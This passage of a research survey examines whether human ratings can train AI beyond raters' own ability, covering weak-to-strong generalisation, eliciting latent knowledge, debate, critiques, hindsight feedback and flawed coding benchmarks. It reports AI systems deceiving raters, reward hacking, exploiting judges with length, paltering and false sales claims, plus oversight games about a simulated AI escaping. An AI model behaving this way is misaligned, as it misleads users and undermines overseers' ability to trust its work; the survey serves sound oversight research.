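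A rough calculation shows why more ratings can favour learning what raters approve of over learning to do the task well. Suppose raters are wrong about 2% of comparisons, always because they miss the same kind of flaw. Out of 1,000 ratings, the rule "do it well" predicts 20 incorrectly, while "do what these raters would approve" predicts them all correctly. Recording the 20 exceptions takes about 140 bits. If describing the raters' blind spot takes more than that, "do it well" is still the shorter explanation of the data. With 100,000 ratings, recording the exceptions takes about 14,000 bits, but describing the blind spot takes no more than before, so the approval rule can become the shorter explanation. (Training does not literally select the shortest explanation, but models do tend to learn simpler patterns first.) If the errors were random, the approval rule would not have this advantage,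 because no rule about the raters could predict them. Burns and colleagues likewise expect that simple training on unlimited data would produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

Theoretical work points the same way. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves, for a regression setting, that

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

where the misfit is how far the trained student still departs from the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The improvement comes from mistakes that the student fails to learn, so a student that reproduces the labels perfectly has no guaranteed improvement. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that, in its own framework, training on biased labels does not lead to the true answer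 even with unlimited data.

Human errors may be easier for a model to copy than a small model's errors. A small model makes mistakes because it lacks capacity, and larger students were less likely than smaller ones to repeat these mistakes. But a language model learns from text written by people, which is full of their misconceptions and of arguments that persuaded them. This training may therefore have prepared it to predict a rater's mistakes, but not a small model's.

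Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's verdict to each question and then asking for the student's opinion, which made copying trivial. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence remedy, and from about 80% to 5% with it. Sycophancy arises in a similar situation, when a user states an opinion before asking a question.

They suggested testing the analogy by having young schoolchildren supervise the strongest models. Few studies have yet tested human supervisors directly, and the closest substitutes come from research on training without labels, discussed below.

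### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, had already examined the theoretical problem behind copying. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if the system took a given sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos they rate highly.

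Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show an old picture, so that the video still looks fine. But a predictor that correctly forecasts such a video must somehow take the tampering into account, so the system contains information that nobody can see in the video, which is the latent knowledge in the title.

An obvious idea is to train an extra part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would label the cases they are sure about, in the hope that the reporter would also answer correctly in harder ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates the predictor's representation of events into an answer. The human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the video.

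| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person watching the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief visibly takes it | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes" |

If the training data contain only the first two cases, both reporters fit them perfectly, so training has no basis for selecting either one. Adding the third case with an ordinary viewer's label makes things worse, because training then penalises the truthful reporter. The same is true of labels from the raters whom the robot gripper fooled.

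The argument does not show that training would produce the human simulator, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters would result. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method that could plausibly fail. A developer who only needs ratings to work most of the time could accept more risk, but would still need evidence about which reporter they had.

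### What data could separate the two

To favour the direct translator, a developer needs cases that would fool the rater but whose true answer is known some other way. One option is for a trusted person to operate the vault, try to deceive the viewers, and then label the cases, since they know what tampering they planned.

This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a very thorough viewer. If there are 100 weaknesses a person could exploit, a reporter that checks for all of them will pass every test people devise but still miss an attack that depends on physics nobody understands. An experiment in the previous section supports the same concern in practice, since a method that detected deliberately planted flaws in programs did little better than guessing on unintended ones.

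AI assistance could help the operator devise harder tests. But Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that even perfect assistance might not be enough, because ordinary training may find useful patterns more efficiently than anyone can explain them to a person.

They also consider favouring the simpler reporter, which would help only if the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but that model has a fixed size, while translation becomes harder as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. If the predictor represents the vault as a vast number of atoms, the translator may need a lot of machinery to identify which of them make up the diamond. And if the predictor already models people, the simulator could reuse that model, adding little complexity. This undermines the premise that "do it well" is the simpler rule.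 They thought penalising slow computation was more promising, since the translator can reuse the predictor's work, but they could not show that it would be enough.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 work, describes another strategy in *ELK prize results*. It uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator has to answer both in the same way, so a developer could reward reporters whose answers differ. It is difficult to make sure that the answers differ because of the diamond rather than some other hidden detail.

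*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a more recent paper, describes training a language model on judgements of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight was, and then asking it to behave as though an ideal evaluator were judging. The model could learn how verdicts change as raters improve. But it has to extrapolate, because an ideal evaluator is better than any in the training data.

### Training on easy cases

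Another approach, called easy-to-hard generalisation, avoids wrong labels by having raters judge only the cases they find easy. The developer hopes that the model will also do well on harder ones.

Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, always with correct labels. The puzzles' difficulty ratings are based on how people do on them, and the cut-offs for easy puzzles ranged from 800 to 1,300. The training improved the models' average performance, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2,000, the models did about the same as without the training, or slightly worse. On language benchmarks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, although including harder examples generally helped.

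*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports more pessimistic results. It sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and found that training helped less the further the test questions were from the training questions in difficulty, whether the test questions were harder or easier. This held across model families and sizes.

These results do not rule out the approach, because a task may only require the model to go slightly beyond what raters can judge. But a developer cannot measure how far it goes without correct answers to some hard cases. The approach also assumes that raters can tell which cases are easy for them, and the evidence in the second section suggests that their confidence is a poor guide. A case may look easy to them when the answer has a hidden flaw.

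### Training without human labels

If the model already represents the task, one could try leaving the raters out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with a method called internal coherence maximisation. It looks for a set of labels that make sense together according to the model, using the score

$$U = \alpha P - I$$

Here P measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, I is the number of logical contradictions, and α sets their relative weight. For example, labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct is a contradiction. Without the contradiction term, the method could score well by giving every example the same label.

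The search begins with a few examples, typically eight, labelled at random. It then picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

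The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of the same model trained on labels from outside.

| Task | Outside labels | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Identifying true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |
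| Choosing the more helpful and harmless chatbot answer | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) | 68.0% |

In the last row, the standard of correctness was a majority vote of four human raters. The model may appear to surpass human supervision only because its labels contained less random error than one person's. If all four raters shared a blind spot, labels that reflected it would have been scored as correct.

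The blog posts are a better test because the bloggers had stated their gender. Five people who tried the task were right 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the model. The researchers also gave the model 48 examples labelled by people, which did not bring out its full ability. This is one of the few comparisons with real human supervisors, but the labels were only 53.8% accurate, so they contained little information.

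In a larger trial, Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons that the model had labelled itself. An assistant trained with this reward model scored about as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and coding. However, the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they do not show whether people with more expertise would have agreed.

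*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. It treats the pretrained model as a measure of simplicity, so the most coherent labels are those with the shortest description in the model's terms. The method should therefore work when the desired concept is the simplest one that fits the examples. However, labels based on what people would believe to be true could be as free of contradictions as labels based on what is true. The result on common misconceptions suggests that the method can still choose the true labels, but people had already written corrections of many of those misconceptions, and no such text would exist for errors that nobody has noticed.

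To demonstrate one failure, Wen, Ankner and colleagues supposed that someone prefers poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only to choose the better poem. The model's labels matched this preference no better than chance. Ratings are still needed to convey what people want, because a model might work out whether the footbridge in the first section will carry a crowd, but not that the client likes slender bridges.

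Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that methods of this kind and easy-to-hard training are usually tested on datasets that are too easy. In those datasets, no feature stands out more than truth, the examples are evenly split between true and false, and every question has an answer the model can give. The researchers built datasets that each lacked one of these properties. No method did reliably well on any of these three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

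Real ratings often lack all three properties. Confident wording may stand out more than accuracy, most answers from a good model may be correct, and some questions may be too hard for both the model and the rater. Wen, Ankner and colleagues expect people to keep writing the principles a model should follow and to check, perhaps with AI help, that the model interprets them as intended.

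## Can raters be helped to judge work beyond their own ability?

A model might be able to give its raters information they lack. It could point out an error in an answer, argue against another model, or break a long piece of work into parts that a person can follow. A person would still give the rating, but with better information. Researchers call this approach scalable oversight, because the help should improve as the models do.

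### Checking and splitting

The approach relies on checking work being easier than doing it, which is often true. Few people can find the two prime factors of 8,633 in their heads, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 equals 8,633. But it can be harder to check that a program is secure than to write one that seems secure, because the checker has to rule out every possible attack.

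If work is too hard to check as a whole, a rater can check it in parts. Someone who couldn't judge a 60-page market report may still be able to tell whether one figure in it matches its source, and an AI assistant could find the source and mark the passage.

Splitting has its own problems. If a rater wrongly objects to 2% of sound parts, a report with 100 sound parts will draw at least one false objection 87% of the time, so somebody has to settle the objections. A flaw can also lie in how the parts fit together. Every beam and joint of the footbridge in the first section might be strong enough, and the bridge could still sway dangerously when a crowd walks in step. An inspector can also ask whether the parts work together, but answering that may take as much expertise as judging the whole bridge.

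### How to test whether help works

A test of assisted raters needs a task on which somebody knows the right answer. Cotra proposed such a test, called sandwiching, in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues formalized it in 2022. Researchers choose a task that experts do well and non-experts do badly, then let the non-experts use a model but not consult the experts. They then measure how close the non-experts come to the experts' performance.

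Suppose non-experts are right 60% of the time alone, experts 90%, and the model 80%. If the non-experts reach 80% with the model's help, they have closed two-thirds of their gap with experts, but they may only have copied the model, in which case a developer could have used the model's verdicts directly. The assisted group has to do better than 80% to show that people contribute something.

The design works only where experts exist, so applying its results to work nobody can judge is an extrapolation. Several recent studies also involve no people. They use a weaker model as the rater, as in Burns and colleagues' experiments, and an automatic check to determine the right answers.

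### Written critiques

The simplest way to help raters is to give them a list of faults in the work. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for model-written code. Some of the flaws listed in the critiques did not exist.

Invented flaws matter more when most of the work is good. Suppose 10 answers in 100 contain an error, and a critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and 20% of the sound ones. This produces 8 real objections and 18 false ones. A rater who believes them all will reject more than twice as many good answers as bad ones, so the critiques help only if the rater can tell real objections from false ones. That is easy when the objection includes an input that supposedly crashes the program, but much harder when the objection is that a legal argument overlooks a precedent.

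Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but that these models were better critics. Whether critiques keep up with stronger models depends on whether the models' skill at criticism grows faster than the difficulty of criticising their answers.

### Debate

There is little reason to expect a critic to be accurate unless it is rewarded for accuracy. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training models to debate each other in front of a rater and rewarding the winner. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than to expose, which would make honest argument the winning strategy.

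Early results on debate were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate questions about long texts in one or two turns, which did not significantly improve the rater's accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported gains when the debaters could read a text that the rater could not. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller or no gains when the rater could see everything.

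In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) infer from this pattern that some of the early gains came from debaters quoting evidence the rater lacked. Quoting evidence would help a rater who sees only part of a trajectory, but would do little for one who sees all of it and doesn't understand it.

Their own experiments tested the second case. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct, and the researchers checked its verdict against tests or the puzzle's hidden answer. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions.

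| Stronger model | AI rater | Task | Change in score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain was 7.3 points. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the AI rater's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and the rater rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Reducing false positives is more useful for training than reducing false negatives, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the policy for the error.

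Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the rater at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the rater must check the critic's claims. In the two failed pairs, the critic was no better than the rater. The rater also did much less of its own checking once it had a critic, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. This is still a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairs. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the data can't separate their effects.

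The AI raters did equally well when the researchers removed the later rounds of debate and kept only the solution and one critique, so the back-and-forth had no measurable benefit. If that also holds for human raters, a developer could skip the debate and give them a single good critique.

A known theoretical weakness of debate is that debaters can use obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but too hard for the rater to evaluate. Even an opponent who is sure that such an argument is wrong may be unable to show where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a different form of debate to reduce this risk. Most theory analyses a single debate in front of a known rater, but Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study what a model learns from many debates in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They prove that a small number of wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what the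 model learns, and that an adversarial debate is not always the best way to learn from a rater.

### Training a policy with a critic

A critic that improves verdicts on finished answers may still not make them a better training target. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this directly at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the rating.)

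The policy, a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution. In the debate version, the policy also critiqued its own solutions, and its reward as critic was the share of votes that rejected the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

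Without a critic, the run showed the usual overoptimisation, and the AI rater's verdicts became less and less informative about correctness. With a critic, they stayed about as informative as at the start for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the correct answers.

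The peak rose by only two points, but Kenton and colleagues consider its persistence more important because developers can't tell from the ratings when to stop training. The peak may have persisted partly because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. The policy therefore changed more slowly and would have taken longer to exploit the rater even if debate itself had no effect.

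The critic also learned to exploit the rater. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the AI rater favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads the players to exploit the rater unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver became more accurate, but the critic won by raising spurious objections.

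The policy exploited the AI rater sooner when the rater was weaker. Adding a round in which the solver answered the critique made up for this, so rebuttals may be more useful in training than they were in Elasky and colleagues' tests of finished answers. A good objection helps only if the rater can recognise it, and even critics trained on the correct answers learned only slowly to convince the rater, perhaps because its votes were noisy and hard to shift.

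### Does the better argument win or the better arguer?

Human raters can also favour length. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy stance, discuss it by text with a person or an AI system, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points out of 100 more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved opinions by a further 4.6 points.

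The debaters did not improve significantly after being coached against the AI system that had beaten them. But when the researchers limited the system to replies of about 50 words at human speed, instead of almost 300 words at once, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero. Much of its persuasiveness apparently came from how much information it could supply.

The study does not test debate, because nobody argued the other side in these conversations. The questions were also about policy and had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether people came to believe more false things. If two equally persuasive models debated each other, their persuasive skill might cancel out, and the rater's judgment would then depend on the facts. This would fail where the wrong answer is easier to argue for, or where the two models cooperate to mislead the rater.

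The study does count against using people as the opponents in a debate. If world champions lose to an AI system at persuasion, a human critic may lose the debate even when the critic is right. Knowing the subject gave listeners little protection. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

Limiting length removed the AI system's advantage here and the critic's advantage in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, so it looks like a sensible precaution for debates with human raters. Its drawback is greatest for work that takes a long explanation to judge.

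### Helpers that check other helpers

If assistants can mislead raters, somebody has to check the assistants. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the idea of splitting up work to this problem. People first choose small tasks they can judge unaided, such as checking a citation, and train assistants on them. With those assistants' help, they judge somewhat harder work, train the next assistants on it, and repeat the process. Each increase in difficulty has to be small enough that the previous assistants can still help people judge the work.

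Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how such a chain would perform. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat it, and give each an Elo rating for skill. They then calculate the overseer's chance of winning with the comparison formula from the first section, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

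In one example, the strongest system is 500 points ahead of the overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead at the game. Direct oversight then succeeds 15% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each overseer is only 50 points behind at the game and succeeds 43% of the time. But both steps have to succeed, so the chain succeeds 18% of the time. A chain of three steps succeeds only 16% of the time, because the added chance of failure outweighs the benefit of making each step smaller.

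The researchers measured how well real language models played four games, then calculated how often the best chain would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability. When two models are that far apart, people comparing their answers would prefer the stronger model's about ten times in eleven.

| Game | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the secret killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
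| Spotting a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate did best because stronger models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading the rater. The rates depend on the rules of each game and are weak evidence about oversight in practice. No people took part, and the debate results rest on the assumption that the two sides opposed each other. The rates also fall further as the gap in ability grows, so on this evidence a chain of helpers still needs a capable first rater.

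### When raters trust the help too much

Assistance also changes how people work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Each person saw the table, the suggestion and the rules for what counted as correct.

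People caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but 31% of errors visible only to someone who understood the rules. Raters most need help with this last kind of error. Everyone received suggestions, so the study can't show whether people would have done better without them.

Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but there was no difference after adjustment for other factors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss that this group accepted more wrong figures. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not help. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors and were more accurate overall.

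Experts overlook an AI system's errors too. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, first alone and then with access to an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the system's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts to check the scores and warned that the system could be wrong, but did not say that they had planted errors.

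The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the accurate ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. The researchers had kept only errors detectable from the video without outside knowledge, so these should have been among the easier errors to find.

The help also had benefits. One video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted this when working alone, but the AI system caught it. On the scores that the researchers had not changed, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, that error was measured against reference scores from a researcher who had read the AI system's comments. Measured against scores that experts gave without AI help, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Nobody rated the videos a second time without help, so some of the improvement may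 come from taking a second look.

The experts also agreed with each other more after seeing the AI system's scores. Dong and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that the help worked, but people who lean towards the same suggestion will agree more whether or not it is right. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors were more systematic when people worked from suggestions and more random when they worked alone.

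When raters all follow the same assistant, the panel can become less accurate even as each rater becomes more accurate. In the third section's example, a majority of 25 independent raters, each right 60% of the time, was right about 85% of the time. If they all follow an assistant that is right 80% of the time, each rater improves by 20 percentage points, but the panel's accuracy falls to 80% and adding more raters no longer helps. The assistant could still help with errors that the raters already shared.

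### Preference data from people and models together

Some developers already help raters judge the comparisons used to train reward models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public comparisons, most of them between texts written by models, and kept 26 million. Fewer than 20 people checked the most important part, fewer than half a million comparisons. The raters had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a model run any code. They could consult leading language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

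Other language models labelled further comparisons, using prompts that included similar examples labelled by people. The researchers trained a reward model on the results, looked for comparisons it got wrong, and collected more labels for similar cases. After eight rounds, this reward model and a second one trained only on the human-checked data helped filter the remaining millions of comparisons automatically.

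The researchers then relabelled the human-checked comparisons in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Who labelled | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The original labels came from people who had used AI tools, so the table shows which method best reproduces assisted judgements. It doesn't prove that people and models together judge better than either alone. Anyone working without the tools would score lower even where the tools had been wrong. For many objective questions, a model had also marked each answer as correct or incorrect before the person read it, much like the suggestions in Beck and colleagues' study. People also discarded the comparisons they couldn't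 decide, so the agreement rates leave out much of the work that was beyond them.

Better evidence comes from a separate test in which Liu and colleagues had the same people label three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help. They added each set to the training data of a reward model that scored 71.0 on a group of benchmarks. Labels made without help raised the score by 0.4 points, those made with a model's notes on what a good answer needed raised it by 1.1, and those made with the full procedure, which used search engines and language models, raised it by 3.2. Some of these benchmarks have checkable answers, but others rely on labels from models.

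The team also used the finished reward models to train policies. A version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four tests of chatbot quality when trained with the new reward model, compared with 31.6 when trained with the team's earlier one of the same size. The new reward model had far more data as well as better labels, so the difference does not show how much the assistance to annotators contributed. Language models grade these tests, and they may share blind spots with the models that helped the annotators.

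### What an assisted rating has to show

An assistant can raise raters' average accuracy without making their ratings a better training target. Suppose the assistant judges 90% of answers correctly, and raters working alone are right 70% of the time, whether or not the assistant is right. With its help, they are right 95% of the time when the assistant is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to 88.5%, but on the answers the assistant misjudges it falls from 70% to 30%. Training could then make those answers much more common.

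A fair test would therefore report separately on cases where the assistant is wrong, and would include errors that models make naturally, since planted ones may be easier to find. The right answers would have to come from a source that did not use the same assistant. The test would compare assisted raters with raters who take a second look without help, and with the assistant's verdicts alone. In the example, the assisted raters score 18.5 points higher than people working alone but 1.5 points lower than the assistant alone.

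Researchers would then have to repeat the test with human raters on the policy's answers after training. Kenton and colleagues made this comparison for an AI rater. To make it for people, researchers would train one policy on assisted ratings and another on unaided ones, and repeat Wen and colleagues' measurement of the false positive rate before and after training each policy.

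## Is it safer to rate results than behaviour?

The previous section described help for people who judge work before anyone has used it. They could instead wait and judge what the work achieved. The client in the first section may be unable to tell whether a footbridge design is sound, but she can see whether the finished bridge holds a crowd. Rating the result is much easier for her, but she might learn that the design was unsound only when the bridge collapses.

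### Shopping advice, rated before and after the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this idea with a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and wants to pay as little as possible. The chatbot has a table of three products' features, and the customer has to ask about them. The researchers score the result as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys a product without the feature. Otherwise the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

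During training, a language model played the customer and chose which of two shops' chatbots had served it better. In one version it chose straight after the conversations, and in the other it chose after a simulation showed it whether its purchase met the requirement.

A small Llama 2 chatbot trained on the immediate choices reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average result was −0.71, meaning that customers would have done better on average to leave the shop without buying anything. Training with simulated hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the result to 0.18.

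A rating given straight after the conversation includes a forecast of how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that forecast more favourable by exaggerating. Once the customer knows the outcome, exaggeration no longer helps. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation of the outcome removes the incentive to deceive, as long as the chatbot's answers don't influence the simulation. When they simulated outcomes with the same small model that served as the chatbot, the result was still positive (0.12). But training can still exploit an error in the simulation that the chatbot didn't cause. If the simulation wrongly gave 8K resolution to every television from one manufacturer, a chatbot that recommended that manufacturer would earn good ratings.

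The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two Llama 3 chatbots, each trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to do. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
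| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Result for the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome was known, the two chatbots looked equally good, so a developer with only the first row of the table would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

The participants were not spending their own money, and there were only ten shopping scenarios. The training feedback came from a model, though the researchers checked it against 30 people in each of ten scenarios. The model's feedback favoured the same shop as the majority every time.

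### What immediate feedback did to the chatbot's claims

In a second paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), most of the same researchers looked more closely at the chatbots trained on immediate feedback. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to the truth. The researchers varied the information the chatbot had about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted.

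| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To check whether the chatbot made more false claims because training had confused it about the facts, the researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions about them and treated the probability it gave each answer as its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between these beliefs and the chatbot's claims. It is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had mostly stopped reporting what it knew, although multiple-choice probabilities are a rough measure of belief.

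Training also made the chatbot "palter" more often, meaning it made true but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Customers' results were 0.49 points lower when the chatbot paltered before training, and 0.89 points lower when it did so afterwards. These figures are less certain than the ones for false claims, because a language model labelled the answers and people often disagreed about what counted as paltering. If the figures are roughly right, they favour rating outcomes, because someone who bought the product would notice a problem that someone checking each sentence for false claims might miss.

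### When hindsight shows too little

Hindsight helps only if the consequences arrive in time and the rater can recognise them. In one of the *RLHS* examples, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models have them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, but could not learn from the purchase that the cheaper model had them too. Most advice has the same problem, since people rarely find out what would have happened if they had ignored it.

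Liang and colleagues also work out how much a rater can miss by looking too early. Suppose rewards arrive in steps, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the rater sees N steps beyond the conversation. Her estimate of the difference between two policies is then off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where the bracket is the range of possible rewards per step. If a step is a month, γ is 0.9 and rewards vary by one point, the limit is 9 points with no hindsight, 2.5 after a year and 0.2 after three years. Three years is a long time to wait for one rating, and a developer would probably have replaced the policy by then.

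The formula also assumes that the rater correctly values what she sees. In the shopping study, the researchers told buyers whether the product met the requirement. Without being told, some people would not notice that their television lacked 8K resolution. Someone who takes a useless remedy for a cold will usually get better, and may give the remedy a good rating.

### Tests that people wrote

Checking results is faster in software, where a developer can run each program against a set of tests and use the outcome as the reward. Nobody has to judge each program, but people still have to write the tests, and they can make mistakes there too. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward came from two easy tests, and after training on it, people accepted the model's wrong programs more often.

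Careful vetting does not remove the problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real coding problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a problem description and writes a change, called a patch, which must pass tests the model never sees. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

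OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the remaining problems, with at least six engineers reviewing each. At least 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description hadn't requested.

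OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. Even if all the other problems were sound, 82 of the 500, or about 16%, would be flawed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had estimated 5–10%.

Training on such tests would reward a model for guessing or remembering hidden details. While solving one of the problems, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from the project's release notes. The tests required that parameter, but the problem description did not explicitly ask for it. All the leading models that OpenAI examined had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions.

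OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were again too strict, but others covered so little that incomplete solutions could pass. This second fault is more harmful for training because it rewards wrong work. Human reviewers found it in 9.4% of the tasks, while AI agents doing the same review found it in 4.1%.

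### Code that passes and code that people would accept

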